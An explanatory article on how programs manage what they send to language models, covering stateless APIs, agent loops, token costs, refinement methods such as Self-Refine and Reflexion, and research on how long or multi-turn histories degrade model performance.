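# Context-window management in multi-agent LLM applications and its effect on iterative self-refinement

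## Context windows, message histories and agent loops

Context-window management means choosing what text a program sends to a large language model with each call. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and it retains nothing once it has answered. A program that holds a long conversation, or has a model work for hours on a piece of software, must therefore resend earlier material whenever the model needs it. In iterative self-refinement, a model drafts something, receives criticism and revises, often many times. Each revision depends on how much of the earlier drafts and criticism the program sends back.

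### What a program sends with each call

Programs use commercial models through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a provider's servers accept. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the API for its Claude models as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also calls each request "independent and stateless". If a user asks for a joke and then for another, the second request has to contain the first question, the first joke and the new question. Otherwise the model would receive only the words "tell me another".

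The earlier messages form an ordered list called the message history, and each message has a role that identifies its source. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions. User messages come from the person, assistant messages are the model's own earlier output, and tool outputs are the text returned when the program ran a search, opened a file or executed code. Alongside this list, the program sends tool definitions, which describe the tools the model may ask for and the inputs they take. Providers format these parts slightly differently (Anthropic's API has a separate field for the system prompt and puts tool outputs inside user messages), but the content is much the same.

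The program controls the message list and can change it. Anthropic points out that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, since developers can write synthetic ones. The model has no other copy of the conversation to compare with, so if the program deletes a failed attempt or replaces fifty messages with a summary, the model continues from the altered version.

Both companies can also keep the list on their own servers. With OpenAI, a developer can pass the identifier of the previous response instead of the text. With Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, later requests send only the new messages, though a thread expires five minutes after its last request. These features let the program send less, but they do not give the model a memory. The earlier messages are still part of its input, and OpenAI bills every earlier input token in the chain as input again.

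### One turn of an agent

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on their results. The software around the model is the framework, which some developers call a harness or a scaffold. It stores the messages, runs the tools and builds each call to the model. The model only writes text. To get a file or a search result, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, and stops. The framework carries out the request, adds the output to the history and calls the model again.

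Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the reasoning that Claude models produce before they answer, uses a question about the weather in Paris as its example. With a system prompt at the head, the finished history looks like this:

| Entry | Role | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | Standing instructions | Developer |
| 2 | User | A question about the weather in Paris | Person |
| 3 | Assistant | A reasoning block, then a call to a weather tool | Model, first call |
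| 4 | Tool output | 20°C and sunny | Framework, after running the tool |
| 5 | Assistant | The answer, in a sentence | Model, second call |

The first call contains entries 1 and 2, and the second contains entries 1 to 4. If the person then asks about tomorrow, the third call contains all five entries and the new question. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes the same pattern for Pi, the company's coding agent, whose requests also include project instruction files.

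A call is one request to the model. A turn, as Earendil and Anthropic's guide use the term, runs from the user's message to the finished answer and may take dozens of calls. Usage varies even within Anthropic, whose agent development kit documentation counts each round trip as a turn, so three rounds of tool calls and a final answer make four turns. Developers can cap the number of rounds or the money spent. Without a cap, the loop continues until the model responds without calling a tool, which can take a long time on a vague request such as "improve this codebase".

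The reasoning block in entry 3 contains the model's working. It comes at the start of an assistant message, before the tool call or answer, and more blocks can appear between tool calls. When the framework returns a tool output to Claude, it must also send back the accompanying reasoning, complete and unmodified, because the model is still in the middle of the same reply. The API never gives the developer the raw text. It returns a summary or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy that Anthropic's servers decrypt when the framework sends the block back. OpenAI's API can also return encrypted reasoning for the program to add to its history.

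On current Claude models, usable reasoning blocks from earlier turns stay in the context and count as billed input, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. A block is usable if the current model can read it and if the system prompt, the tools and every message before it are unchanged. When an edit breaks that condition, the API rejects the request or drops the affected blocks, depending on the settings. A framework that edits an old message may therefore lose the reasoning that came after it.

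### Tokens and the context window

Models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and longer words break into several tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token averages about four characters in Gemini models, and 100 tokens equal roughly 60 to 80 English words.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call. OpenAI's definition includes input, output and reasoning tokens, so a history that nearly fills the window leaves the model little room to reason or reply.

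The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens, or some 600,000 to 800,000 English words by Google's token-to-word ratio. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with a maximum output of 128,000. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input, reasoning and output, according to 杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, in the Chinese technology outlet DoNews.

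In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) recalls that Google's Gemini 1.5 expanded context windows from about 128,000 tokens to a million in 2024, raising hopes that developers could stop selecting what to include and put everything in. Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout then offered 10 million tokens but never caught on. The leading models have stayed at around a million since, and Breunig thinks the extra room mostly allowed new kinds of failure.

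What happens at the limit depends on the software. In the simplest case, which Earendil describes, the provider rejects the request with an error and the session cannot continue as it is. The framework can then start an empty conversation, which loses earlier decisions and unfinished work, or shorten the history. It usually does the latter by compaction, which replaces older messages with a model-written summary. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later models, the API returns an error if the prompt and output together exceed the window. With older models, it silently cut the text. OpenAI instead warns that output may be truncated.

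Some chat applications instead run the window on a first-in, first-out basis. AI Toolbox describes this behaviour in a guide to Gemini, with the oldest tokens falling out of the window. A developer notices an error, but a rolling window lets the work carry on without its opening messages, which are often where the user stated the task.

### How resent input adds up

Because the program resends everything with each call, the total text that a model processes grows much faster than the conversation does. If the history gains 1,000 tokens per call, the first call sends 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the third 3,000, not counting the system prompt.

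| Calls so far | Input of the latest call | Total input of all calls |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 55,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 210,000 |
| 40 | 40,000 | 820,000 |

Each call is only a little larger than the one before, and the history grows in a straight line. The total does not. Going from 10 calls to 20 multiplies it by 3.8, and going from 20 to 40 multiplies it by 3.9. In general, if every call adds *m* tokens and the system prompt and tool definitions take up a fixed *F*, then *n* calls process

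*nF* + *m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens of input. For large *n* the second term dominates, and it rises roughly with the square of the number of calls. An agent with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions that adds 2,000 tokens per call will, after 100 calls, have a last request of 210,000 tokens, comfortably inside a million-token window. By then the model has processed 11.1 million tokens of input. What counts is the number of calls, so a single question from the user that sets off 100 rounds of tool use costs as much as 100 short exchanges of the same size.

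With prompt caching, a provider reuses stored computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charges less for those tokens. The beginning has to match exactly, so a change anywhere in the history makes the provider recompute everything after it.

Caching saves a lot of money for an agent that only ever adds to its history. At the prices TrustList gives for GPT-6.2 Astra ($8 per million input tokens, $0.40 for cached ones and $10 for writing to the cache), the 11.1 million tokens above would cost about $89 without caching and about $6.50 if every call found all the earlier material in the cache. Even with caching, the cost still grows with the square of the number of calls, because the total number of cached tokens does. Once a request's input passes 272,000 tokens, OpenAI also doubles its input and cache rates and raises the output rate by half. These higher rates apply to every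 token in the request, so a long history becomes expensive well before it reaches the limit of the window.

### Stored record, model input and trained knowledge

People may mean different things when they talk about what a model "remembers", including the stored record and the model's input. The stored record is whatever the framework or the provider has kept, such as a session file on a laptop, a database, or the response objects that OpenAI saves for 30 days by default. The context window doesn't limit the size of this record. The model's input is the part of the record that the framework includes in a particular call, and only that part of the record affects the answer.

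The stored messages and the model's input can differ even if nobody has deleted anything. Anthropic gives the example of a conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 and back. Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's reasoning blocks, so the API leaves them out of its input. When the conversation returns to Fable 5.1, the blocks are available again because the stored messages never changed. The reasoning is permanently lost only if the developer's own code removes it from those messages.

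Trained knowledge is what the model learned from its training data. Anthropic contrasts that data with the context window, which it compares to working memory. A call uses trained knowledge but does not change it. When a user corrects a model's mistake, the correction changes only the message history, so it lasts as long as the framework keeps sending it.

Knowledge from training that doesn't fit the task can enter the message history and stay there. Breunig retells a case from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played an old *Pokémon* game as a test. In the 1996 original, the player gets past a thirsty guard by giving him lemonade, but in the 2004 remake the guard needs tea. The model spent many hours looking for the tea, most likely because of training data about the remake. Breunig uses the case as an example of an error that gets into the context and that the model then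 cannot get past.

### Several agents, and loops that revise

A multi-agent application divides a task among several agents, each with its own instructions and usually its own message history. Anthropic's *Features overview* describes a service in which one agent hands work to others, each of which works in a separate thread. Every call is still stateless, so an agent has no information about another agent's work unless the framework copies it across or both have access to the same files. Separate histories also reduce the total input. If each call adds 1,000 tokens to its history, a hundred calls in one history process 5.05 million input tokens, while five agents making 20 calls each process 1.05 million, not counting the messages they need to coordinate. The drawback is that an agent can make mistakes because a relevant message is in another agent's history.

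A refinement loop is a series of rounds in which a model produces a draft, receives feedback and revises. The feedback may come from the same model, another model or a checker such as a software test suite, and the loop ends when the work passes or the framework reaches a limit. Anthropic sells a version called Outcomes, in which the developer writes a rubric and a separate grader checks the agent's work against it until the work meets the target. A refinement loop is an agent loop whose history fills up with rejected drafts of the same work. If a draft takes 4,000 tokens and the feedback on it 1,000, then after ten rounds the history holds 50,000 tokens, and nine of its ten drafts are out of date. For the next call, the framework can send the full history, the latest draft and its feedback, or just the original task.

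## What a refinement loop carries from one round to the next

Self-Refine and Reflexion are two influential refinement loops published in 2023. Self-Refine resends every earlier draft and comment, while Reflexion usually drops the failed attempt and keeps a short written lesson about it.

### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, with no extra training. The loop runs as follows:

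1. The model receives the task, *x*, and writes a first draft, *y₀*.
2. The model receives the task and the latest draft, *yₜ*, and writes feedback on it, *fₜ*.
3. If the feedback contains a stop signal, or the loop has reached its limit, the program returns *yₜ*.
4. Otherwise the model receives the task, every draft and all the feedback so far, and writes *yₜ₊₁*. The program then goes back to step 2.

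With *M* for the model and *p* for the refinement instructions and their worked examples, step 4 is

*yₜ₊₁* = *M*(*p*, *x*, *y₀*, *f₀*, *y₁*, *f₁*, …, *yₜ*, *fₜ*)

The paper first gives a simpler formula, *M*(*p*, *x*, *yₜ*, *fₜ*), and then explains that the program uses the longer one so that the model can avoid repeating past mistakes. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Self-Refine in the simpler form, with only the latest draft and its feedback sent to the model. Two implementations of Self-Refine may therefore carry quite different histories. In either version, the feedback step receives only the latest draft, so it cannot detect that it is repeating a complaint from two rounds ago or that the previous draft was better.

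The history never grew long in these experiments, because the loop stopped after at most four iterations. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely by task. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 on dialogue responses, but only from 92.9 to 93.1 on maths problems. The model could rarely find its own mathematical errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

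Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over the three models, the score for making code faster was 22.0 for the first draft and 27.0, 27.9 and 28.8 after one, two and three revisions. Later revisions helped more when the task was to write a sentence that included up to 30 given concepts. That score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7, probably because a draft can miss many concepts and each revision adds a few more.

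Madaan and colleagues tested the value of the feedback by making it generic or removing it. When asked to rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. They also examined 35 failures and attributed nearly all of them to the feedback and only 6% to the revision step. Their case for resending the older drafts was an intuition, which these tests did not check.

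### Reflexion

An agent's failed attempt can run to dozens of actions and tool outputs, so resending it takes many tokens. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work between three roles. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt using a test suite, a hand-written rule or another model. A model in the third role then reads the attempt, the score and any stored lessons, and writes a new lesson. The actor starts again from the beginning with the lessons in its prompt.

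"Reflexion: Language Agents with Verbal Reinforcement Learning" gives an example from AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, in which an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent searched the drawers, found the mug on desk 1, overlooked the lamp on the same desk and went to desk 2, where it tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. It wrote that on the next attempt it would go to desk 1, find the lamp and then look for the mug, and that attempt took three actions.

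The paper limits the stored lessons to "usually" one to three, to fit the context windows of the time. The agent kept its last three lessons in AlfWorld and in HotPotQA, a set of questions that require reading several Wikipedia articles, but only one in programming. The programming prompt also contains the previous code and the unit-test results, which makes this version closer to a latest-draft loop with a lesson added. The code that Shinn and colleagues released for the HotPotQA experiments can be set to give the next attempt nothing, the last attempt, a lesson, or both the last attempt and a lesson.

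Reflexion completed 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks over 12 trials, while an agent that started from scratch each time stopped improving after six or seven. On HotPotQA, with the relevant articles supplied, adding a written lesson to the last attempt raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, Reflexion solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 in one attempt.

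The usefulness of the lessons depended on the quality of the evaluation behind them. On 50 hard problems in the Rust programming language, GPT-4 solved 60% on the first try. With lessons but no tests, it solved 52%, because it kept editing programs that already worked. With tests but no lessons, it stayed at 60%, and with both it reached 68%. On another Python benchmark, MBPP, Reflexion did slightly worse than plain GPT-4 because the model's own tests too often passed a wrong program. Reflexion also made no progress on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the lessons were unhelpful and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials.

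### Five ways to build the next prompt

*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats deciding what to carry forward as choosing a function that takes the history of attempts and returns the context for the next one. The table lists five such functions, where *k* is the highest-scoring round so far and *r* is a written lesson. The token counts assume a task of 1,000 tokens, drafts of 1,500, feedback messages of 500 and lessons of 200, with at most three lessons kept.

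| Carried forward | Input to the next revision | Tokens in the eighth revision call | Tokens in all eight |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Full history | *x*, *y₀*, *f₀*, …, *yₜ*, *fₜ* | 17,000 | 80,000 |
| Latest draft and its feedback | *x*, *yₜ*, *fₜ* | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| Best draft so far and its feedback | *x*, *yₖ*, *fₖ* | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| Lessons only | *x*, *rₜ₋₂*, *rₜ₋₁*, *rₜ* | 1,600 | 12,200 |
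| Task only | *x* | 1,000 | 8,000 |

With full history, the first revision call contains the task, one draft and one feedback message, totaling 3,000 tokens, and each later call adds another 2,000. The total over *n* revisions is 1,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 80,000 when *n* is 8. The latest-draft loop sends 3,000 tokens in every call. At Self-Refine's limit of four iterations, full history uses 24,000 tokens and the latest-draft loop uses 12,000, but by 20 revisions the totals are 440,000 and 60,000.

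These figures leave out the calls that write the feedback, which add 20,000 tokens to any of the options if each call reads the task and one draft. They understate the total for the lessons-only loop further, because a call has to read each failed attempt and its feedback to write the lesson. Eight such calls process at least another 24,000 tokens.

Prompt caching narrows the cost gap. A full-history prompt only grows at the end, so at the GPT-6.2 Astra prices given earlier, the 80,000 tokens cost about 64 cents without caching and 20 cents with it. The latest-draft loop costs 19 cents without caching, and caching would save less there because most of the prompt is new each time. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to discard the history in a short loop on a model with cheap caching.

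The options also differ in what information they leave out of the prompt. Suppose a program crashes on empty input, and the model fixes this in the next draft after receiving feedback. The next round's feedback is that the program is slow, so the model rewrites it. In a latest-draft loop, the prompt no longer includes the feedback about empty input, so the rewrite may bring the crash back. The model also has no record of which fixes it has already tried or whether the draft before last was better.

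Carrying the best draft forward protects against getting worse, provided the scoring is reliable. But when a revision fails, the program returns to the same draft and feedback, so the next prompt is identical to the last, and only randomness in the model's output keeps it from repeating the failed change.

A model given only the lessons from earlier rounds must write the whole piece again and may break parts that worked. If a lesson is wrong, nothing in the prompt contradicts it. If the model is given only the task, each attempt is independent, and feedback can only help the program choose the best one. Including the full history avoids these problems, but it also keeps every failed draft in the context, which may lead the model to make similar errors in the next attempt.

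Some loops fall between these options. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) calls the latest-draft loop "sequential refinement" and compares it with a method that writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a summary under a fixed token limit, and starts the next round from that summary.

### Twelve rounds with only the latest draft

In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested 12-turn refinement loops that carry very little history from one turn to the next. They gave four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) 50 tasks in each of three areas: scientific ideas, data-science code and hard maths problems. From the second turn on, the model received only its previous answer and a one-line instruction. The instruction was either vague, such as "improve it", or specific, such as a request for faster code or more detail in each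 step of a proof.

This is less than any latest-draft loop in the table carries, since the prompt contained neither the original task nor any feedback on errors. Javaji and colleagues left these out deliberately to test how well a model sticks to the original aim without reminders.

In code, the best results came on the first turn. Claude passed the unit tests on 90% of tasks in one condition, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Under vague instructions, Claude's programs also grew to more than 40 times their original length. The missing task description must explain part of the drop in pass rates, because a model that no longer has it can make sensible revisions that still fail the tests.

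Claude's ideas drifted when it was repeatedly asked to make a proposal about ocean currents more novel. It began with swarms of small sensors, moved to engineered plankton in the second turn and quantum-entangled organisms in the third, and by the twelfth was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. The judge, a Gemini model, rated the idea's originality at 6 out of 10 in the first turn and 9 from the third, while feasibility fell from 5 to 1. Asking for practicality instead raised the scores for feasibility and clarity close to full marks by the eighth turn.

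Maths was the exception. Claude's average accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over the 12 turns, and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%, with most of the new correct answers arriving in turns 8 to 12. Final accuracy depended heavily on the instruction. It reached 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama when the instruction was to give more detail in each step, but was often below 20% when the instruction was to try an alternative method. Llama's 82% is doubtful because it would put a small model ahead of Claude on problems chosen for their difficulty, and because the grader was another model that read all 12 attempts together. Still, it is plausible that asking for more detail helps, since writing out each step could make a mistake easier to detect.

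One maths run shows the harm that forgetting can do. The task was to find the value of *n* from which a certain graph is connected, and the answer is 14. Claude began with 15, found the correct answer in the third turn and kept it for four turns, then went back to 15 in the seventh turn and stayed there. With the full history, the earlier argument for 14 would still have been in the prompt. A best-draft loop with a reliable checker would have returned the correct answer.

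### When more rounds help

Later studies suggest that the content of the feedback matters more than the number of rounds. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and five models a task and an earlier answer, then let them revise the answer without any new information. On multiple-choice maths questions, the models' accuracy changed by between −1.8% and +0.6%, while people improved by 6%. On guessing a film's star rating from a review, every model got worse and people got better. Tao and colleagues' explanation is that a first answer contains no information about the correct answer that the model could not already have worked out from the task. Most of the models were from 2024, but two from the GPT-5 series showed the same pattern. *RefineBench* (2025) reported a similar result for 34 models over five turns, with Claude Sonnet 4 gaining 0.8% when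 nobody told it what to fix.

Polishing prose is different, because the draft already contains nearly everything the model needs. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times, sending the title, the instructions and the latest version each time. With randomness set to a minimum, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the last changed 0.03%. On average, an abstract stopped changing after 2.6 rounds. A Gemini judge preferred the final version in all ten cases it was given. These results don't resemble the drift that Javaji and colleagues saw. A likely reason is that every prompt included the instructions, which told the model to keep every claim and number.

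Loops with an outside check can improve for longer. The system in *ATLAS* (2026) translates compiled programs back into a form that a compiler can work on, using compilation and runtime errors as feedback. The share of translations that ran correctly rose from 56.9% to 94.5% in five rounds, but reached only 95.0% after seven. In *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026), a model revises written instructions for agents after seeing how they perform. The average score rose from 67.3% to 76.6% in two rounds, then fell to 75.3% in the third.

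A small gain in the first round is not always a reason to stop refining. In *GameAnything* (2026), which has coding agents build playable games, Qwen3.8-Flash gained 0.8 points after one round and 14.8 after three. It then scored 50.0 at $1.90 per task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 51.4 without refinement at $0.26 per task.

More rounds can also improve one quality at the expense of another. In *ASTRA* (2026), answers to 674 technical support tickets went through five rounds with a model as judge. The answers became slightly more complete but no more accurate, and general explanation tended to replace error codes and parameter values. A loop that carries forward only the latest draft cannot recover these details unless the program supplies the source material again.

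### What newer systems carry

*LabBook* compares several of the options directly. Its agent writes programs for problems such as packing circles into a square, and an evaluator scores each one. The agent carries forward the latest program, its results, and about a page of notes that it rewrites every round. It can also look up any earlier program in a complete log. Yuan and colleagues ran six variants for 30 rounds on nine tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They divided each score by the best score any variant achieved on that task, so 1 is the maximum.

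| Carried into the next round | Mean score | Mean cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latest program, notes, lookup of earlier programs | 0.998 | $0.140 |
| Latest program and lookup, no notes | 0.979 | $0.143 |
| Every earlier program and result | 0.949 | $0.315 |
| Latest program, notes and best program so far | 0.941 | $0.150 |
| Latest program and notes | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| Task only | 0.873 | $0.118 |

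The comparison covered only nine tasks and one model, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. But full history cost more than twice as much as notes with lookup and did no better. Notes without lookup did worse than full history, presumably because a summary of a program is a poor substitute for its code. In one longer run, the agent found a strong program in round 33 and then failed to beat it 43 times. In round 77 it looked up the old program, added two new ideas and set a new best score. A latest-draft loop would have lost that program long before round 77, and a best-draft loop would have kept it without any record of the 43 failures.

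Two other systems were tested with and without such a record. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) rewrites the documentation that agents read about their tools. For two rounds, it did about equally well with or without a memory of earlier edits. Then the version without memory largely stopped improving. On one of the two measures, the version with memory led by 4% after the first round and by 76% after the fifth. *AReaL-TIK* (2026), which speeds up the low-level code that trains AI models, used 7 million tokens when its agent had records of other attempts and 10 million when it had only the current best version. The records had little effect on the final speed of the code.

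Too much history, or the wrong kind, can also make results worse. *PaperBanana-Interact* (2026) revises scientific diagrams over several rounds of requests. Sending all earlier images instead of a text summary used 37% more input tokens. The system became slightly less likely to forget old requests but satisfied fewer new ones (73.5% against 77.2%). In *A General LLM Framework for Query Refinement* (2026), a summary of the history combined with a record of the best solutions so far likewise gave the best results, outperforming the complete conversation.

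The same kind of history can help on one task and hurt on another. In *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026), sending a list of recent approaches and their scores, rather than only the program under revision, raised the result on a signal-processing problem from 0.66 to 0.71. On DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, it lowered the number of correct test answers from 116 to 99 out of 150. Letting the agent fetch earlier programs on demand gave 0.75 on the first task and 119 correct answers on the second.

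## How long histories affect a model's performance

A model's answers can get worse long before its context window is full. The model may make less use of facts in the middle of the input, reason less well simply because the input is long, or do badly when the user reveals the requirements over several turns instead of all at once. Researchers have isolated each effect with a different experiment, and all three can occur in a long refinement loop.

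### Facts in the middle of the input

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Only the order of the text changed, so any change in accuracy had to come from position. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the useful passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages it scored 56.1%, slightly better than with the answer in the middle. These prompts were only about 3,000 tokens long.

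The cause remained unclear. Models without instruction training showed the same U-shaped curve, so instruction training was not the cause. The smallest Llama 2 model did better only when the passage was near the end of the input, while the larger ones did better when it was near either end. Claude 1.3 hardly showed the effect, scoring between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the passage was.

The position where models did worst also changed as inputs grew. *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favoured the most recent text. In long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start, where a refinement loop usually has its task statement.

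Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that the position of information in a long text made no notable difference in simple lookups. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, by hiding a sentence at 11 positions in the text and asking about it. Position still mattered when models had to copy out one word repeated up to 10,000 times with a single different word somewhere in the sequence. They were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning.

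### Length without lost information

Although position made little difference in Chroma's lookup test, length did. Accuracy fell as the researchers added irrelevant text, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. (Chroma makes a database for retrieving text, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly.)

Its most realistic test used LongMemEval, a set of questions about past chats between a user and an assistant. Models answered 306 questions, once with the whole chat history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model family did much better with the short version. Letting the models reason first improved both scores but did not close the gap. The Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they declined to answer when unsure. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied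 that the history did not give the dates of two events, although it gave both.

That test measures how much a long history hurts performance in practice, but a model can fail it either by not finding the relevant messages or by not using them properly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated these two causes. They took short problems and inserted thousands of tokens of unrelated essays between the evidence and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the same problems was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

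The essays might still have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues removed the distraction in stages:

- They replaced the essays with blank space. At 30,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding up three numbers from a list still fell by 48 points.
- They masked the filler, so that the model's computation skipped it and only the distance between evidence and question remained. Across four tasks, Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, lost between 7.9 and 50 points.
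- They moved the blank space in front of the evidence, which put the evidence right next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

Larger commercial models mostly held up better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths, 1 on multiple-choice questions and nothing on adding numbers. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the maths. Claude lost 6 points on the maths but 67.6 on multiple-choice questions, a larger drop than any of the small models had above. That figure is uncertain, because the paper gives Claude identical results on two different tasks and calls the model Claude 3.5 in one place and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in another. The effect varied so much by model and task that these results are a poor guide to how a leading model would handle 30,000 tokens today.

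Du and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the loss to an uneven distribution of positions in training, which gives models less practice with some positions than others. The masking result fits this explanation well, because only position changed. But the loss when the evidence and question were side by side cannot come from the distance between them, which stayed the same. Breunig describes another possible cause, context distraction, in which the model relies on a growing context at the expense of what it learned in training. That could matter in a history full of tool outputs, but it doesn't explain why blank space reduces performance.

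### Requirements spread over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models can do from a single message and revealed them piece by piece. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one per turn. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, so that it could respond to the model's questions.

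The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, with ten runs of every conversation. Average performance was 39% lower when the requirements arrived over several turns. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the same pieces came in a single message, so rewording was not the main reason for the drop. Length was not the main reason either, because every conversation stayed under 20,000 tokens and most under 8,000. Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the requirements with two of the models. The table gives average scores on code, database queries, maths and actions (calls to outside software).

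| How the model received the requirements | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message listing them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The second and last rows end with much the same list of requirements. The main difference is that a conversation with failed answers comes before the list in the last row, where GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than in the second.

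Most of the performance loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran the same tasks repeatedly, measuring ability as the 90th percentile of the scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Over several turns, ability fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but a small difference early in the conversation could make a run go wrong. Setting randomness to its minimum did not fix this. Warning the model that the user might leave things out raised scores by only about 1%.

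Part of the problem may be that models answer too early. On code and maths, Laban and colleagues found an average score of 30.9 when the model first proposed a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and some problems may be more likely to prompt early answers. But a model that answers early has to guess whatever the user hasn't mentioned yet, and the models often kept those guesses after the user gave the real requirements. Their answers also got longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a single message.

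A document's position in the conversation also had some effect. In a summarisation task with documents supplied over eight turns, 20% of the citations in the last summary went to documents from the eighth turn and only 8% to those from the second or third.

Splitting up a task does no harm if each piece stands on its own. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. Performance drops when a new requirement changes the whole answer.

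Researchers disagree about the deeper cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the ability but misjudge what the user wants. ICLR (2026), which named Laban and colleagues' paper an outstanding paper, pointed to a gap between most training data and the way people use models. Training can remove much of the effect. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer a task split across several messages as they would answer the full instruction, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

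### How much newer models have improved

The multi-turn effect has shrunk in code, but not clearly elsewhere. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, several of them from 2026, on 414 of the same tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7% with a single message and 55.4% over several turns. The next table compares two of the newer models with two that Laban and colleagues tested. Each cell shows the score with one message, followed by the score over several turns.

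| Task | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code | 96.6 / 72.6 | 78.0 / 65.6 | 96.0 / 93.0 | 97.0 / 88.0 |
| Maths | 91.7 / 70.7 | 85.4 / 70.0 | 95.2 / 76.7 | 95.2 / 65.1 |
| Database queries | 93.0 / 46.0 | 93.9 / 34.9 | 94.4 / 43.0 | 94.4 / 42.1 |
| Actions | 94.7 / 62.9 | 95.4 / 33.3 | 86.5 / 41.4 | 95.2 / 51.0 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer models because Chen and colleagues scored only the final response, whereas Laban and colleagues gave credit for the best answer at any point in the conversation. Something in the test also seems to be limiting the database scores, since five of the eight models got either 42% or 43% over several turns despite their differences. Still, the improvement in code is large, and Chen and colleagues suggest that progress in conversational and agentic coding may explain it.

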